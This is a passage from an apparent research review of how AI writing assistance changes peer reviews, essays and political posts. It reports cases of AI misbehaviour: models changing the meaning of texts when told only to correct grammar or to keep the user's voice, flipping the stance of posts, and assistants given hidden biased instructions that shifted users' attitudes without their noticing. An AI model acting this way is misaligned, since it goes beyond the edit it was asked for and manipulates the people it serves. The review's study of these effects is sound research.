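The paper claims that AI reviews put less weight on significance, based on two criteria, relevance and impact. The percentages are relative, so a few more mentions can double the figure for a criterion that human reviewers seldom mention. AI reviews still cited clarity as a strength more often than reproducibility.

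Complaints about clarity may drop because a language model can summarise a confusing paragraph without the effort that makes a tired human reader notice it. The coding procedure may also contribute. GPT-4o could choose only three weaknesses per review, and Emi found that AI reviews are longer. If they raise more points, a complaint about clarity can drop out of the top three even when it is still in the text. A language model also did all the coding, and it may read AI prose differently from human prose.

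In the paper's results section, the average score is 4.43 for AI reviews and 4.13 for human ones, on a scale from 0 to 10. That difference of 0.3 points, or about 7%, is smaller than the full point given in the abstract.

AI scores also seem to contain less information about a paper's quality. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compared human and AI reviews of 8,015 papers that had both. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 71% for AI scores. Human scores still predicted acceptance better among papers with at least two reviews of each kind. If the models had only reworded their users' opinions, we would expect both kinds of score to predict acceptance about equally well. However, the people making the final decisions read the reviews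 and may have given less weight to those that looked AI-generated.

### Reading the pooled reviews as a change in values

Suppose a researcher collects all ICLR reviews to find out what machine-learning scientists value, without knowing that some are AI-generated. If 21% of the reviews are AI-generated and the rest resemble the human ones in the comparison, the mixing equation predicts that complaints about clarity will fall by 12% and praise for reproducibility will rise by 29%. The researcher might conclude that the field has become more rigorous and less concerned with clear writing, even though human standards had not changed.

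With *Sem-Detect*'s share of 5%, the same calculation gives a fall of 3% and a rise of 7%. The many AI-edited reviews would make both changes larger, but Abdulhai and colleagues' comparison excludes them, so it can't show by how much.

If 21% of reviews are AI-written and score 0.3 points higher than human reviews, they would raise the average score by only 0.06 points. ICLR's change of scoring scale is a larger problem for comparing scores over time. Reviewers could choose 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10 in 2024 and 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 in 2026, so a change in the average between those years would be hard to interpret even without AI reviews.

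Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, measured how the content of peer reviews changed over time. They used a classifier to assign sentences from 188,198 ICLR and NeurIPS reviews, dating from 2016 to ICLR 2025, to eight aspects of a paper, such as originality, soundness and clarity. After language models spread, reviews gave more space to summaries and surface-level clarity, and less to originality and replicability. The difference was larger between AI-assisted reviews and the others.

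Wu and colleagues found the opposite of what Abdulhai and colleagues found on clarity and reproducibility. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Wu and colleagues counted how often each aspect came up, while Abdulhai and colleagues counted only the top three strengths and weaknesses. The reviews in the earlier data came from older models, and Wu and colleagues' method looks for any AI assistance, not just complete generation. Whatever the reason, researchers can't use the gap between AI and human reviews from one study to correct another year's data.

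### Is it the model or the reviewer?

Abdulhai and colleagues say that language models have begun to change the criteria researchers use to judge science. Comparing two reviews of the same paper rules out the explanation that AI reviewers had better or different papers, but it doesn't rule out differences between the reviewers.

Those differences are probably large. The dissertation links estimated AI use to reviews submitted close to the deadline and to reviewers with low confidence in their assessments. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) also describes how conferences assign papers according to reviewers' expertise and preferences. One reviewer of a paper may know its subject well and write unaided, while another is poorly matched to it and uses a model. The second reviewer might have been more generous and made more generic comments even without AI.

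Emi argues that the higher scores show reviewers letting the model judge the paper, since a model that only reworded their opinions would leave the average unchanged. But if hurried reviewers are both more lenient and more likely to use AI, AI reviews will have higher scores even when every reviewer chose the score without AI. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* also mentions earlier community analyses that found the opposite gap, with AI reviews harsher than human ones.

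#### The AI Review Lottery

Russo Latona and colleagues made two comparisons to get closer to a causal answer. The first used 3,357 ICLR 2024 papers with at least one AI-assisted review and two human reviews. They used one human review as a reference for the paper's quality and compared the AI-assisted review's score with that of another human review. The AI-assisted score was 0.14 points higher on average (95% interval 0.08 to 0.19). When the two scores differed, the AI-assisted score was higher an estimated 53.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect.

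The second comparison tested whether this affects a paper's outcome. The team matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a paper that had only human reviews. The two had the same number of reviews and the same scores on all but one. For example, if a paper had human scores of 6 and 5 plus an AI-assisted review, its match had a 6, a 5 and one other human score. When several papers qualified, the team chose the one whose abstract and reviews were most similar in meaning.

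Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Among borderline papers, whose shared scores averaged between 5 and 6, the acceptance rate was 73.6% for those with only human reviews and 4.9 points higher for those with an AI-assisted review. A small shift in scores can therefore matter to individual authors even though it hardly changes the average.

Both comparisons control for the paper but not the reviewer, so the 0.14 points could come from the models, from the kind of reviewer who uses them, or from both. Russo Latona and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't distinguish reviewers who used a model to improve their own text from those who copied a model's review.

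#### A randomized policy

The ICML 2026 experiment addresses the difference between reviewers by randomly assigning a subset of papers and reviewers to one of two policies. The conservative policy banned language models, while the permissive one let reviewers use them to understand the paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

Mean scores hardly differed, at 3.31 and 3.32, and the acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and the researchers who oversaw the process rated them slightly higher.

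This is good evidence that allowing limited assistance had little effect on scores, but weak evidence about the effect of AI use itself, because many reviewers ignored the rules. Pangram estimates that 52% of reviews were human-written under one policy and 37% under the other, so AI use differed by only 15 percentage points. If AI assistance raised a score by 0.14 points, as at ICLR 2024, that difference would raise the average by about 0.02 points. This is only a rough guide because the two conferences use different scales, but an effect of that size would be very hard to distinguish from zero.

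The additional AI use under the permissive policy was probably also milder than average, because the policy encouraged polishing rather than delegation, though 36.5% of surveyed reviewers under it admitted to at least one forbidden use. Kim and colleagues measured scores, decisions, confidence, length and quality, but not which criteria reviews named. The evidence that AI changes those criteria still comes from comparing reviewers who chose to use it with those who didn't.

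## Essays and political opinions: experiments on AI-assisted writing

When people choose for themselves whether to use a language model, we can't tell from their texts how much the model changed their opinions, because users may have thought differently from non-users to begin with. Researchers can get better evidence from experiments in which they decide who gets access to a model, have a model revise a draft that its author also revised, or collect an aided and an unaided text from the same person. Two 2026 papers describe such experiments, and their main results seem to conflict. Abdulhai and colleagues found that essays became more neutral with heavy AI use, while Röttger and colleagues found that AI made people's opinions look more extreme.

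### A hundred essays on money and happiness

Abdulhai and colleagues, whose comparison of ICLR reviews appears in the previous section, also ran a trial in which 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 participants to write without AI and gave the other 55 a chat window with GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked.

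Many of the 55 people who could use the model hardly used it. Twelve refused to let it write any of their essay, and others asked it only for facts or feedback. The researchers therefore split the group into 28 light users and 27 heavy users before analysing the essays. A light user was someone who said the model had generated less than 40% of their text and whose chat log was consistent with this.

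GPT-4o then judged whether each essay argued for the claim, argued against it or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than in the control group. If the reported t-test compares these two shares, its result fits about 19 neutral essays out of 45 in the control group (42%) and about 19 out of 27 among heavy users (70%). At the control group's rate, the 27 heavy users would have written about 11 neutral essays, so the difference is only about eight essays. The paper gives two p-values for this finding, 0.017 and "< 0.036", both below the usual threshold of 0.05.

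A bigger problem is that the experiment randomly assigned access to the model, but not heavy use. People without a firm view on money and happiness may be the most willing to let a model write the essay. The randomized comparison is between the control group and everyone with access. If the 28 light users wrote neutral essays at the control group's rate of 42%, about 12 of them did so. That would bring the total to 31 of the 55 people with access, or 56%. In groups this small, a gap between 42% and 56% would arise by chance about one time in six.

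Sorting alone could explain the whole result only if the light users were much less neutral than the control group, with about four neutral essays out of 28. Embeddings of the essays provide weak evidence against this, because the light users' essays lay among the control group's while the heavy users' essays formed a separate cluster. But embeddings reflect topic and style as well as stance, so two similar clusters could still contain different numbers of neutral essays.

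The published chat logs suggest how a model's answers can make an essay more neutral. When one light user asked how money leads to happiness, the model called the relationship "complex and multifaceted", listed seven ways in which money helps, and then added several qualifications. The participant took the arguments and wrote an essay in favour. Pasting in the whole answer would have produced a more balanced essay than a person might have written alone.

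Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group did, but they were about as satisfied with the result. Their essays also contained about half as many pronouns, so a value measure based on statements such as "I believe" would have less to count.

### Three models and 86 students revise the same drafts

Abdulhai and colleagues avoided the problem of self-selection in a second test, which used essays written in 2021 by 86 university students. Each student drafted an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised the draft. The researchers gave the original drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with and without the expert's comments, so they could compare each AI revision with the student's own.

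The students' revisions moved the essays' embeddings slightly and in different directions. When asked for a general revision, the models moved them further and mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained no human essay. The models cut the frequency of pronouns by 40–60%, whereas the students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models also made positive words 37–54% more common and negative words 24–38% more common.

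A large shift in an essay's embedding doesn't prove that the opinion changed, since more formal wording would also cause one. Abdulhai and colleagues argue from examples that the models pushed essays towards support for self-driving cars. In one example, a student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks and that "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked to edit for grammar, reversed the comparison to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready but deleted "perhaps". This is a serious error for a grammar edit, but a few examples can't show how often such errors occur.

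#### Grammar-only instructions

According to the paper's abstract, models significantly alter the meaning of a text even when they are given expert feedback and told to make only grammar edits. Without the feedback, grammar edits shifted the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013 on one embedding scale. With it, the shifts were about three times as large, at 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini.

The likely reason is that the expert's comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning. A model given these comments along with the instruction "Revise this essay for grammar" has two conflicting tasks, and some of the shift may come from following the comments. People who only want proofreading don't usually attach a critique of their argument. The students' revisions are also a poor baseline for proofreading, because the students were responding to the comments too.

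The paper's results for "minimal edits" need similar caution, because the prompt told the models to rewrite the essay at a similar word count, not to make minimal changes. On a second embedding scale, this prompt moved the essays by 0.24 to 0.35 for Gemini and GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for grammar edits by the same models. The instruction can change the size of the shift five-fold or more.

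### The same writers with and without AI

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, collected both kinds of text from the same people. Their main study involved 1,501 British adults, representative of the population in age, gender and race. Each writer received three political propositions at random from a pool of 100, such as one on compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. The pool covered left-wing and right-wing positions equally. For each proposition, the study went as follows:

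1. The writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points and then wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.
2. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o received one of these three inputs (the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph) and produced its own paragraph.
3. The writer edited the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then chose which version they would rather use to explain that opinion to someone.
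4. Readers who knew nothing about the use of AI rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes of the text and its author.

10,017 readers rated 10,008 paragraphs, with about ten readers per paragraph. Every writer appears on both sides of the comparison, so the result can't come from differences between people who like AI and people who don't.

Writers edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and usually changed very little when they did. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, preferred their own in 16% and had no preference in the rest. The main analysis leaves out the 16%, on the grounds that people would not publish a version they liked less, but the results held with those cases included.

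AI assistance changed the readers' impressions on all 29 attributes. These are some of the average shifts on scales from 0 to 100:

| What readers rated | Shift with AI assistance |
|---|---|
| How informative the text was | +23.4 |
| Writer's optimism | +9.6 |
| Clarity of the text | +9.5 |
| Writer's confidence | +7.8 |
| How extreme the writer's stance was | +4.5 |
| Writer's friendliness | +4.5 |
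| Writer's openness to other views | −0.8 |
| Writer's anger | −3.7 |

Readers also guessed that the writers were better educated, richer and more likely to be native speakers of English.

The 4.5 points measure movement away from the middle of the scale in either direction, so the average can stay the same even when the texts become more extreme. Suppose readers place the texts of half a population at 30 and those of the other half at 70. If AI moves each group 4.5 points outward, to 25.5 and 74.5, average support stays at 50, but the gap between the groups grows from 40 points to 49. A researcher who measured that gap would conclude that the population had become more polarised, even though its opinions hadn't changed. (The next section covers models that favour one side of an issue.)

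#### Less variety

On 22 of the 29 attributes, readers' ratings varied less for AI-assisted paragraphs than for human ones. For confidence, the standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5. Writers on opposite sides of an issue can therefore seem further apart in their opinions while sounding more alike in other ways, such as how confident they sound.

Part of the reason is that AI changed weak writing most. Writers whose own paragraphs seemed unusually hesitant (the 10th percentile) gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those at the 90th percentile gained 2.6. Chance may somewhat exaggerate this contrast, because some paragraphs score low through bad luck, such as drawing harsh readers, and any second version would tend to score closer to the average. But such chance can't explain why the ratings of AI-assisted texts are less spread out overall.

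Loss of variety affects some measures even when the average stays the same. Hesitation is information about values, since a society whose members are unsure about a moral question differs from one whose members are firmly divided. If AI makes hesitant people sound confident, that difference becomes harder to see in text.

#### How much the writer supplies

The average shift was nearly the same for all three models, between 8.6 and 8.8 points across the 20 attributes with a 0–100 scale. The writer's input mattered more. The average shift was 10.5 points when the model received only the rating and 10.2 when it received bullet points. When it received the full paragraph, the shift was 6.0 if it was told to "improve" the text and 4.8 if it was told to "rewrite" it.

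Starting from a complete human draft removed about half of the shift, which helps quantify the difference between AI-generated and AI-edited text. Anyone correcting a value series would therefore need to know how much of the text people write before they turn to a model. Which model they use may matter less, but all three models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may differ more.

### Warnings, prompts and reranking

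Röttger and colleagues asked the writers how acceptable they would find each kind of shift, on a scale from 0 to 100. Writers welcomed help that made their texts seem clearer (80.8 on average) or more informative (72.5). They generally disliked AI changing how others saw their political opinions, emotions or background, and they rated making their stance seem more extreme at 35.0.

The team then ran an experiment with 669 new writers to test whether people accept these shifts because they don't know about them. Some writers had to acknowledge a warning before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing a version. Depending on the group, the warning was that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, that it tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, or both. None of the warnings reliably affected how often people edited the AI text or preferred it.

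Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. That seems too strong, because the warnings described a general tendency and didn't show writers how their own paragraphs had changed. Someone can believe that AI exaggerates opinions and still miss it in a well-written text that supports their view. A better test would show each writer how readers had rated the two versions.

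A further experiment, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, tried to change the text itself. It used only bullet points as input. Without any intervention, AI made stances seem 7.4 points more extreme. An instruction to preserve the writer's stance reduced this to 6.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

Reranking worked better, cutting the shift to 3.4 points, less than half of what it had been. The AI model wrote several versions of each paragraph, and two other models were trained on the ratings from the main study. One predicted how extreme readers would find the stance in each version, and the other used the bullet points to predict how extreme they would find the writer's own paragraph. The system then chose the version with the smallest mismatch between the two predictions, penalising exaggeration more heavily than moderation.

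But after reranking, writers preferred the AI paragraph in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. Reranking also removed about a quarter of the gains in apparent confidence and clarity, because readers tend to see clear, confident writers as more extreme. A company that trains its assistant on user approval therefore has a reason to keep the exaggeration, even if its users say they don't want it.

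### More neutral or more extreme?

The two teams' findings on stance look contradictory, but their experiments differed in almost every relevant respect:

| | Abdulhai and colleagues (trial) | Röttger and colleagues (main study) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Essay on a broad question about life | Paragraph on a specific political proposition |
| What the model knew of the writer's opinion | Only what the user chose to type | A rating, a list of reasons or a full paragraph |
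| Comparison | Heavy users and a control group | Two texts by the same writer |
| Measure of stance | GPT-4o sorted essays into for, against or neutral | Readers rated the stance from 0 to 100 |

The most important difference is probably the model's input. A model given only the question "Does money lead to happiness?" has no opinion to argue for and tends to present several sides. A model told that the writer agrees with a proposition at 75 out of 100 will usually argue for it, and may leave out the doubts that kept the writer from answering 100, which would make the opinion sound stronger than it is.

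How readily people take a neutral position also depends on the question. The control group's many neutral essays suggest that "it depends" is a natural answer to whether money leads to happiness. It is a less natural answer when someone has to explain their position on compulsory vaccination.

Some of the conflict may also come from the outcome measures. A reader who can't tell what a confused paragraph is arguing will probably place its author near the middle of the scale. If AI makes the paragraph clearer, the rating will move away from the middle even if the opinion is no stronger. GPT-4o's three categories can't capture this change in an essay that already took a side, and they don't separate essays that hesitate from essays that argue firmly for a middle position.

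With m between 0 and 1, the editing equation from the first section, mx + (1 − m)ν, fits only one of these results. It pulls every text towards the point ν, much as heavy AI use did in the essay trial. Röttger and colleagues found that AI pushed texts on both sides away from the middle, which requires an m above 1. For example, if readers place a writer's own text 25 points from the middle and the AI version 29.5 points from it, m is 1.18. A researcher who corrected political posts with a factor taken from the money essays would make the error larger. Testing the explanation given here would require repeating one of the experiments and varying only whether the model knows the writer's opinion.

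### When writers say the AI version is more accurate

Röttger and colleagues call the shifts distortions, but the writers' own explanations give a reason to doubt that word. In 52% of the cases where they preferred the AI paragraph, the writers said it was because it reflected their opinion better than their own text did. Most people aren't professional writers, and a paragraph they write for a survey can easily leave out a reason or sound less sure than they are. They had already written their own version, so choosing the AI one saved them no work. If they are right, AI-assisted text could be a better record of what people think than unaided text.

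The reply is weaker than the 52% suggests, because that figure covers only cases in which writers preferred the AI text. Across all cases, the share is about a third. The reply also conflicts with what the writers said about specific shifts. About 69% objected to AI making their stance seem more extreme. Since each writer contributed three cases and writers preferred the AI text in 63% of all cases, in at least 32% of cases a writer who objected to such a shift still preferred the AI text.

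Those writers may still have been right about their own paragraphs, because the 4.5 points are an average and some AI versions were no more extreme than the originals. Exaggeration is also easier to reject in the abstract than to spot in a fluent paragraph that makes one's case. Or writers may have noticed it and decided that the gain in clarity was worth it.

A more direct test compares the readers' impressions with what the writers reported about themselves. Röttger and colleagues found that readers judged the writers less accurately from the AI version, whereas they should have judged them more accurately if AI only helped people express what they already thought. This is the study's best evidence for calling the effect "distortion". But they report it as an overall result, with confidence as their example, so it is weaker evidence about stance. The test also treats the writers' self-reports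 as true, although people don't always know how confident they are.

The essay trial also suggests that writers' approval of a text is a poor guide to how accurately it represents them, since heavy users were as satisfied with their essays as other participants were, even though they said the essays were not in their voice.

Even if the writers are right, the reply fails for measuring change over time. In 2015, people wrote their opinions without AI, and their prose kept its hesitation and gaps. If a quarter of the texts in 2026 are AI-assisted and each reads as 7.8 points more confident, average expressed confidence will be about 2 points higher than it would have been without AI. The new texts may describe their authors better, but that rise wouldn't mean people had become more confident.

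### When the assistant has an opinion of its own

Writers may also endorse AI text because it has changed their minds. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, using a deliberately biased assistant. They asked 1,506 people to answer a Reddit-style post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, which appeared letter by letter about a second and a half after a participant stopped typing. Participants could accept a suggestion word by word or ignore it.

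The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. With a single instruction at the start, the model followed participants who argued strongly for the opposite view, so the researchers had to insert another instruction just before each participant's latest sentence. This fits the idea that a model tends to go along with an opinion once the writer has stated it.

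The assistant's bias affected both the participants' posts, which 500 independent judges rated, and their answers to a survey afterward. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants did not notice the bias, and people were also swayed in an experiment on another topic.

The survey result matters more for measuring values than the posts do. Participants answered the survey without AI suggestions, so the shift was in their stated attitudes. In the mixing equation, this is a change in H, the score of human writing. If the effect lasted, a researcher who removed every AI-assisted text from a collection would still find the assistant's influence in what its users later wrote without help. Participants took the survey right after the task, so it can't show whether the effect lasted.

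Later work by overlapping teams extended the finding to more divisive topics. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes also moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Mor Naaman, a member of the team, told Scientific American that warning people about the bias before or after the task did not help. These experiments show that a one-sided assistant can shift attitudes, but they don't show how far ordinary assistants do, because ordinary assistants' biases are weaker and may differ between topics.

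Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how AI suggestions influence writers. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions with an opinionated assistant. Suggestions often arrived before people had worked out what they wanted to say, so the writers began to judge the model's ideas instead of producing their own. People who saw a suggestion on a topic were more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for text accepted directly from the model. Yet the writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

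A feeling of control is therefore weak evidence that an opinion is the writer's own. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study should have been less open to this influence, because they had rated the proposition, given their reasons and written a full paragraph before they saw any AI text. People who are offered AI text before they have written anything don't have that protection.

AI-assisted text can also influence its readers. In another experiment by Röttger and colleagues, 7,996 people rated their agreement with political propositions before and after reading a paragraph. On a 100-point scale, AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further towards the writer's position than human ones did. The advantage was 2.87 points where AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer most, and close to zero where it had changed them least. But AI changed weak paragraphs most, so the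 larger advantage may partly reflect how unconvincing the human versions were, and doesn't prove that the distortion itself persuades people.

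## AI-edited posts in a social network: from altered text to altered opinion

In Röttger and colleagues' experiments, a paragraph went from one writer to a few readers and no further. On a social network, the readers also write posts, some of them with the same AI tools, so a small push in each text could build up as opinions pass from person to person. Tsirtsis and colleagues, whose editing equation appears in the first section, measured which way language models push the opinions in posts. They then used a mathematical model to work out how such a push could affect a whole network.

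### Which way the models push

The study covers nine language models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) and two writing tasks. In the drafting task, a model turned a one-sentence argument from the web into a social media post. In the improvement task, it reworked an old tweet in response to requests such as "Make the following post more engaging". The texts covered 13 contested topics. Every prompt included an instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning.

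Tsirtsis and colleagues scored each text before and after AI editing with the stance classifiers described in the first section, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The directional bias is the average change in score over a sample with similar numbers of texts on each side. If a model only made every opinion sound stronger, supporters' scores would rise, opponents' scores would fall, and the average would hardly change.

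The average moved for nearly every combination of model and topic. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (2026), a summary of the study by Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, says the models favour gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and disfavour atheism and the death penalty. One feminist tweet said sarcastically that wanting a better world apparently made its author ugly. Llama 3.1 8B turned this into a proud statement that standing up for equality made the author "unapologetically beautiful", and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97.

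The main analysis leaves out edits that moved a text to the other side of 0.5, because few people would publish a post that contradicts them. These flips are common, though, and they give a more concrete picture than an average change in score. This table shows how often they happened with four of the models:

| Topic | Direction of flip | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
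| Feminism | Against to in favour | 61% | 52% | 30% | 19% |
| Gun control | Against to in favour | 32% | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Marijuana legalisation | Against to in favour | 26% | 19% | 20% | 15% |
| Death penalty | In favour to against | 22% | 21% | 17% | 11% |
| Atheism | In favour to against | 19% | 17% | 5% | 2% |

Flips in the opposite direction never exceeded 4% on these topics. Some flips are obvious. For example, a Ministral model edited a tweet that mocked alarm about melting ice and carried the hashtag "climatechangehoax", and the edited version had the hashtag "ClimateAction".

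Other flips may be classifier errors. The classifiers label about 82% of human posts on feminism correctly, and they do it by comparing a text with the average post on each side. If anti-feminist tweets are usually rude, a polite version of one may resemble the average feminist tweet even though it still opposes feminism.

As a check, Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma to hold political views ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The bias shifted as expected, and the push in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the instructions became more conservative. The scores therefore respond to a model's slant. But a classifier that rated all polished text as slightly more feminist would also pass this check, so the check doesn't show that a score change of zero means no change of opinion. The team recommends repeating the measurement with human judges.

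Llama and Qwen models mostly push posts in the same direction, so their effects add up across a large collection of posts instead of partly cancelling. Anyone measuring values from these posts therefore can't assume that the errors will cancel because people use many different models.

### Why atheism is an exception

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether the opinions in a model's output predict its editing bias. They had models complete a statement about each topic that began with "I believe that", and scored the completions. Models whose completions were more favourable to a topic also tended to push posts further in its favour, with a correlation of 0.41.

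A correlation of 0.41 means that stated opinions account for about 17% of the variation in editing bias. The correlation is based on 30 data points, from five models and six topics, but the models behave so similarly that the points are far from independent. With only six independent points, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance.

Atheism was an exception. The models expressed a positive opinion of it, but their edits tended to shift posts against it. Correcting a series of posts about religion using the models' stated opinions would therefore push the estimate in the wrong direction.

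The published examples suggest that the shift towards religion could come from a change in tone, although the study doesn't test this. Many of the tweets classed as "against atheism" are devotional, while those in favour make fun of religious belief. One tweet in favour says that Jesus "wasn't real", and Gemma's improved version says that his story "continues to inspire and challenge us today". A model that makes texts warmer and less offensive would push this collection towards religion with or without a bias against atheism.

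The same habit could explain why Gemma moved posts in favour of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, a pattern that is hard to attribute to political preference. Editing bias would then depend on how each side usually expresses itself as well as on the model's stated views. The exception isn't universal, since GPT-5.6 Luna flipped slightly more posts towards atheism (3.6%) than away from it (1.5%). Researchers have to run real posts through a tool to find out how it changes posts on a given topic.

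### From one edit to a whole network

Tsirtsis and colleagues built on a model of opinion change that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person has an innate opinion, which they start with and never entirely give up. Their stubbornness, λ (the Greek letter lambda), is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much weight they give to it. In each round, people read one another's posts and update their opinions:

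new opinion = λ × innate opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts they read

The average gives more weight to the contacts who influence a person more. Without AI, each post shows its author's current opinion, x. With AI, it shows a transformed opinion instead:

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

As in the first section, ν is the point the AI system pulls every text towards, and m is the weight the author's own opinion keeps.

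Consider a network in which everyone has an innate opinion of 0.50 and a stubbornness of 0.3, and the AI system edits all posts with m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8. A single edit moves a text from 0.50 to 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53. People who read these posts update to 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.53 = 0.521. They then write posts from this new opinion, the AI system edits them again, and so on:

| Round | Opinion people hold | Opinion their posts show |
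|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.530 |
| 1 | 0.521 | 0.549 |
| 2 | 0.534 | 0.561 |
| 3 | 0.543 | 0.568 |
| Long run | 0.557 | 0.581 |

The process settles where another round changes nothing, so x = 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × (0.9x + 0.08). Solving this gives x = 0.206/0.37, or about 0.557.

People's opinions therefore end up 0.057 higher, almost twice the 0.03 that a single edit adds to a text. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI system to an invisible neighbour who influences everybody and never changes opinion. In the example, this neighbour has a weight of 7% in each round (0.7 × 0.1) but 19% in the final opinion, because other people's posts already contain its influence from earlier rounds.

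If everyone is equally stubborn and each person's total influence on others is the same, the shift in people's average opinion is

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × the average effect of a single edit

Here the multiplier is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9, but it depends heavily on stubbornness, λ. With λ = 0.6 it would be about 0.6, so people's opinions would shift less than a single edit shifts the texts. For m = 0.9, the network amplifies the bias only if λ is below about 0.47.

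### Altered text and altered opinion

At the end of the example, a researcher who scores the posts finds a value of 0.581 and knows that it was 0.50 before the AI system arrived. Of the 0.081 increase, 0.057 is a real change in people's opinions and 0.024 exists only in the text.

The split doesn't depend on how strong the editor's bias is. Rearranging the update rule shows that, once opinions have settled,

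change in people's opinions = (1 − λ) × change in their posts

With λ = 0.3, 70% of the change in the posts is real, for any m and ν. With λ = 0.9, only 10% would be. Predicting how far people's opinions have moved would therefore require knowing how strongly people respond to what they read, as well as the editor's bias.

If the researcher had the original drafts, or could undo every edit, the score would be 0.557. That score correctly measures what people now think, but not what they would think without AI, which is 0.50. As with the opinionated assistant in the previous section, removing AI text from the collection can't restore the old value.

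If the editing stops, the model predicts that the posts drop to 0.557 at once, because they show people's real opinions again. Those opinions then drift back to 0.540, 0.528 and eventually 0.50, because the model holds innate opinions fixed. That is a strong assumption. Someone who has held a view for years may come to regard it as their own, and the shift would then be permanent.

### Testing the assumptions

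#### Everyone's posts are edited

In the uniform example, every post passes through the AI system. If only a random quarter of people used it, people's average opinion would settle at about 0.517 and the posts would average 0.524. The effect shrinks roughly in proportion to use.

Tsirtsis and colleagues relaxed this assumption in simulations that used real networks but artificial opinions. The largest set of results came from a network of about 81,000 Twitter users with 1.8 million follower connections. In the main setting, 40% of users started with opinions around 0.75 and the rest around 0.25, and average stubbornness was 0.3. A fixed share of users had all their posts edited, and the size of each edit was based on how Gemma 3 12B had edited real texts on the topic.

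On abortion, the average opinion stayed on the "against" side without AI and became more favourable as more people used the editor. When 60% of people used it, the average shifted by up to 8.9 times the effect of a single edit. The shift was largest where people were not very stubborn, and where the two camps were almost equal in size and the editor favoured the smaller one.

The figure of 8.9 is the highest ratio across many settings. The ratio can be high because the average effect of a single edit is close to zero, so it doesn't mean that opinions moved far. Using Gemma 3 12B probably also makes the shifts larger than many other models would, because it flipped far more texts on most topics than GPT-5.6 Luna did. And 60% is a high rate of use. Entrepreneur reports that LinkedIn's chief executive, Ryan Roslansky, found people less interested in the site's AI writing suggestions than he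 had expected.

A further set of simulations let stubbornness and AI use vary over time. People became less stubborn when the posts they read differed more from their innate opinion, and used AI less when they held strong views. The average opinion moved further towards the AI system's side when people with strong views avoided AI more, and when people held on to their innate opinions more firmly. This is the opposite of the main simulations, where less AI use and more stubbornness both made the shift smaller. The paper doesn't explain the reversal, so this extension only weakly supports the main result.

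#### Opinions are single numbers

The model assumes that readers perceive the same opinion in a post as the classifiers do, and that their own opinions move towards it. Some of the published examples make this hard to believe. In one tweet, the writer jokes about repeatedly being asked whether they will become a vicar, and about being scared that it might happen. Gemma 3 27B's version asks for prayers and "maybe a sign". The classifiers' score on atheism fell from 0.23 for the original to 0.06 for the rewrite, but neither version argues about atheism, and the rewrite seems unlikely to make a reader more religious.

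A single number also can't show whether an edit changed a post's stance, its confidence or only its tone, and these changes may affect readers differently. A more enthusiastic post might persuade readers or put off those who disagree, but the averaging rule allows only for persuasion.

#### Influence follows fixed weights

*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) cites experiments that validated the Friedkin–Johnsen model in small and medium-sized groups. But *Cascade-driven opinion dynamics on social networks* (2025) points out that this validation comes from offline settings, where people discuss things directly. Online, people learn about their contacts' opinions indirectly, from posts, comments and shares.

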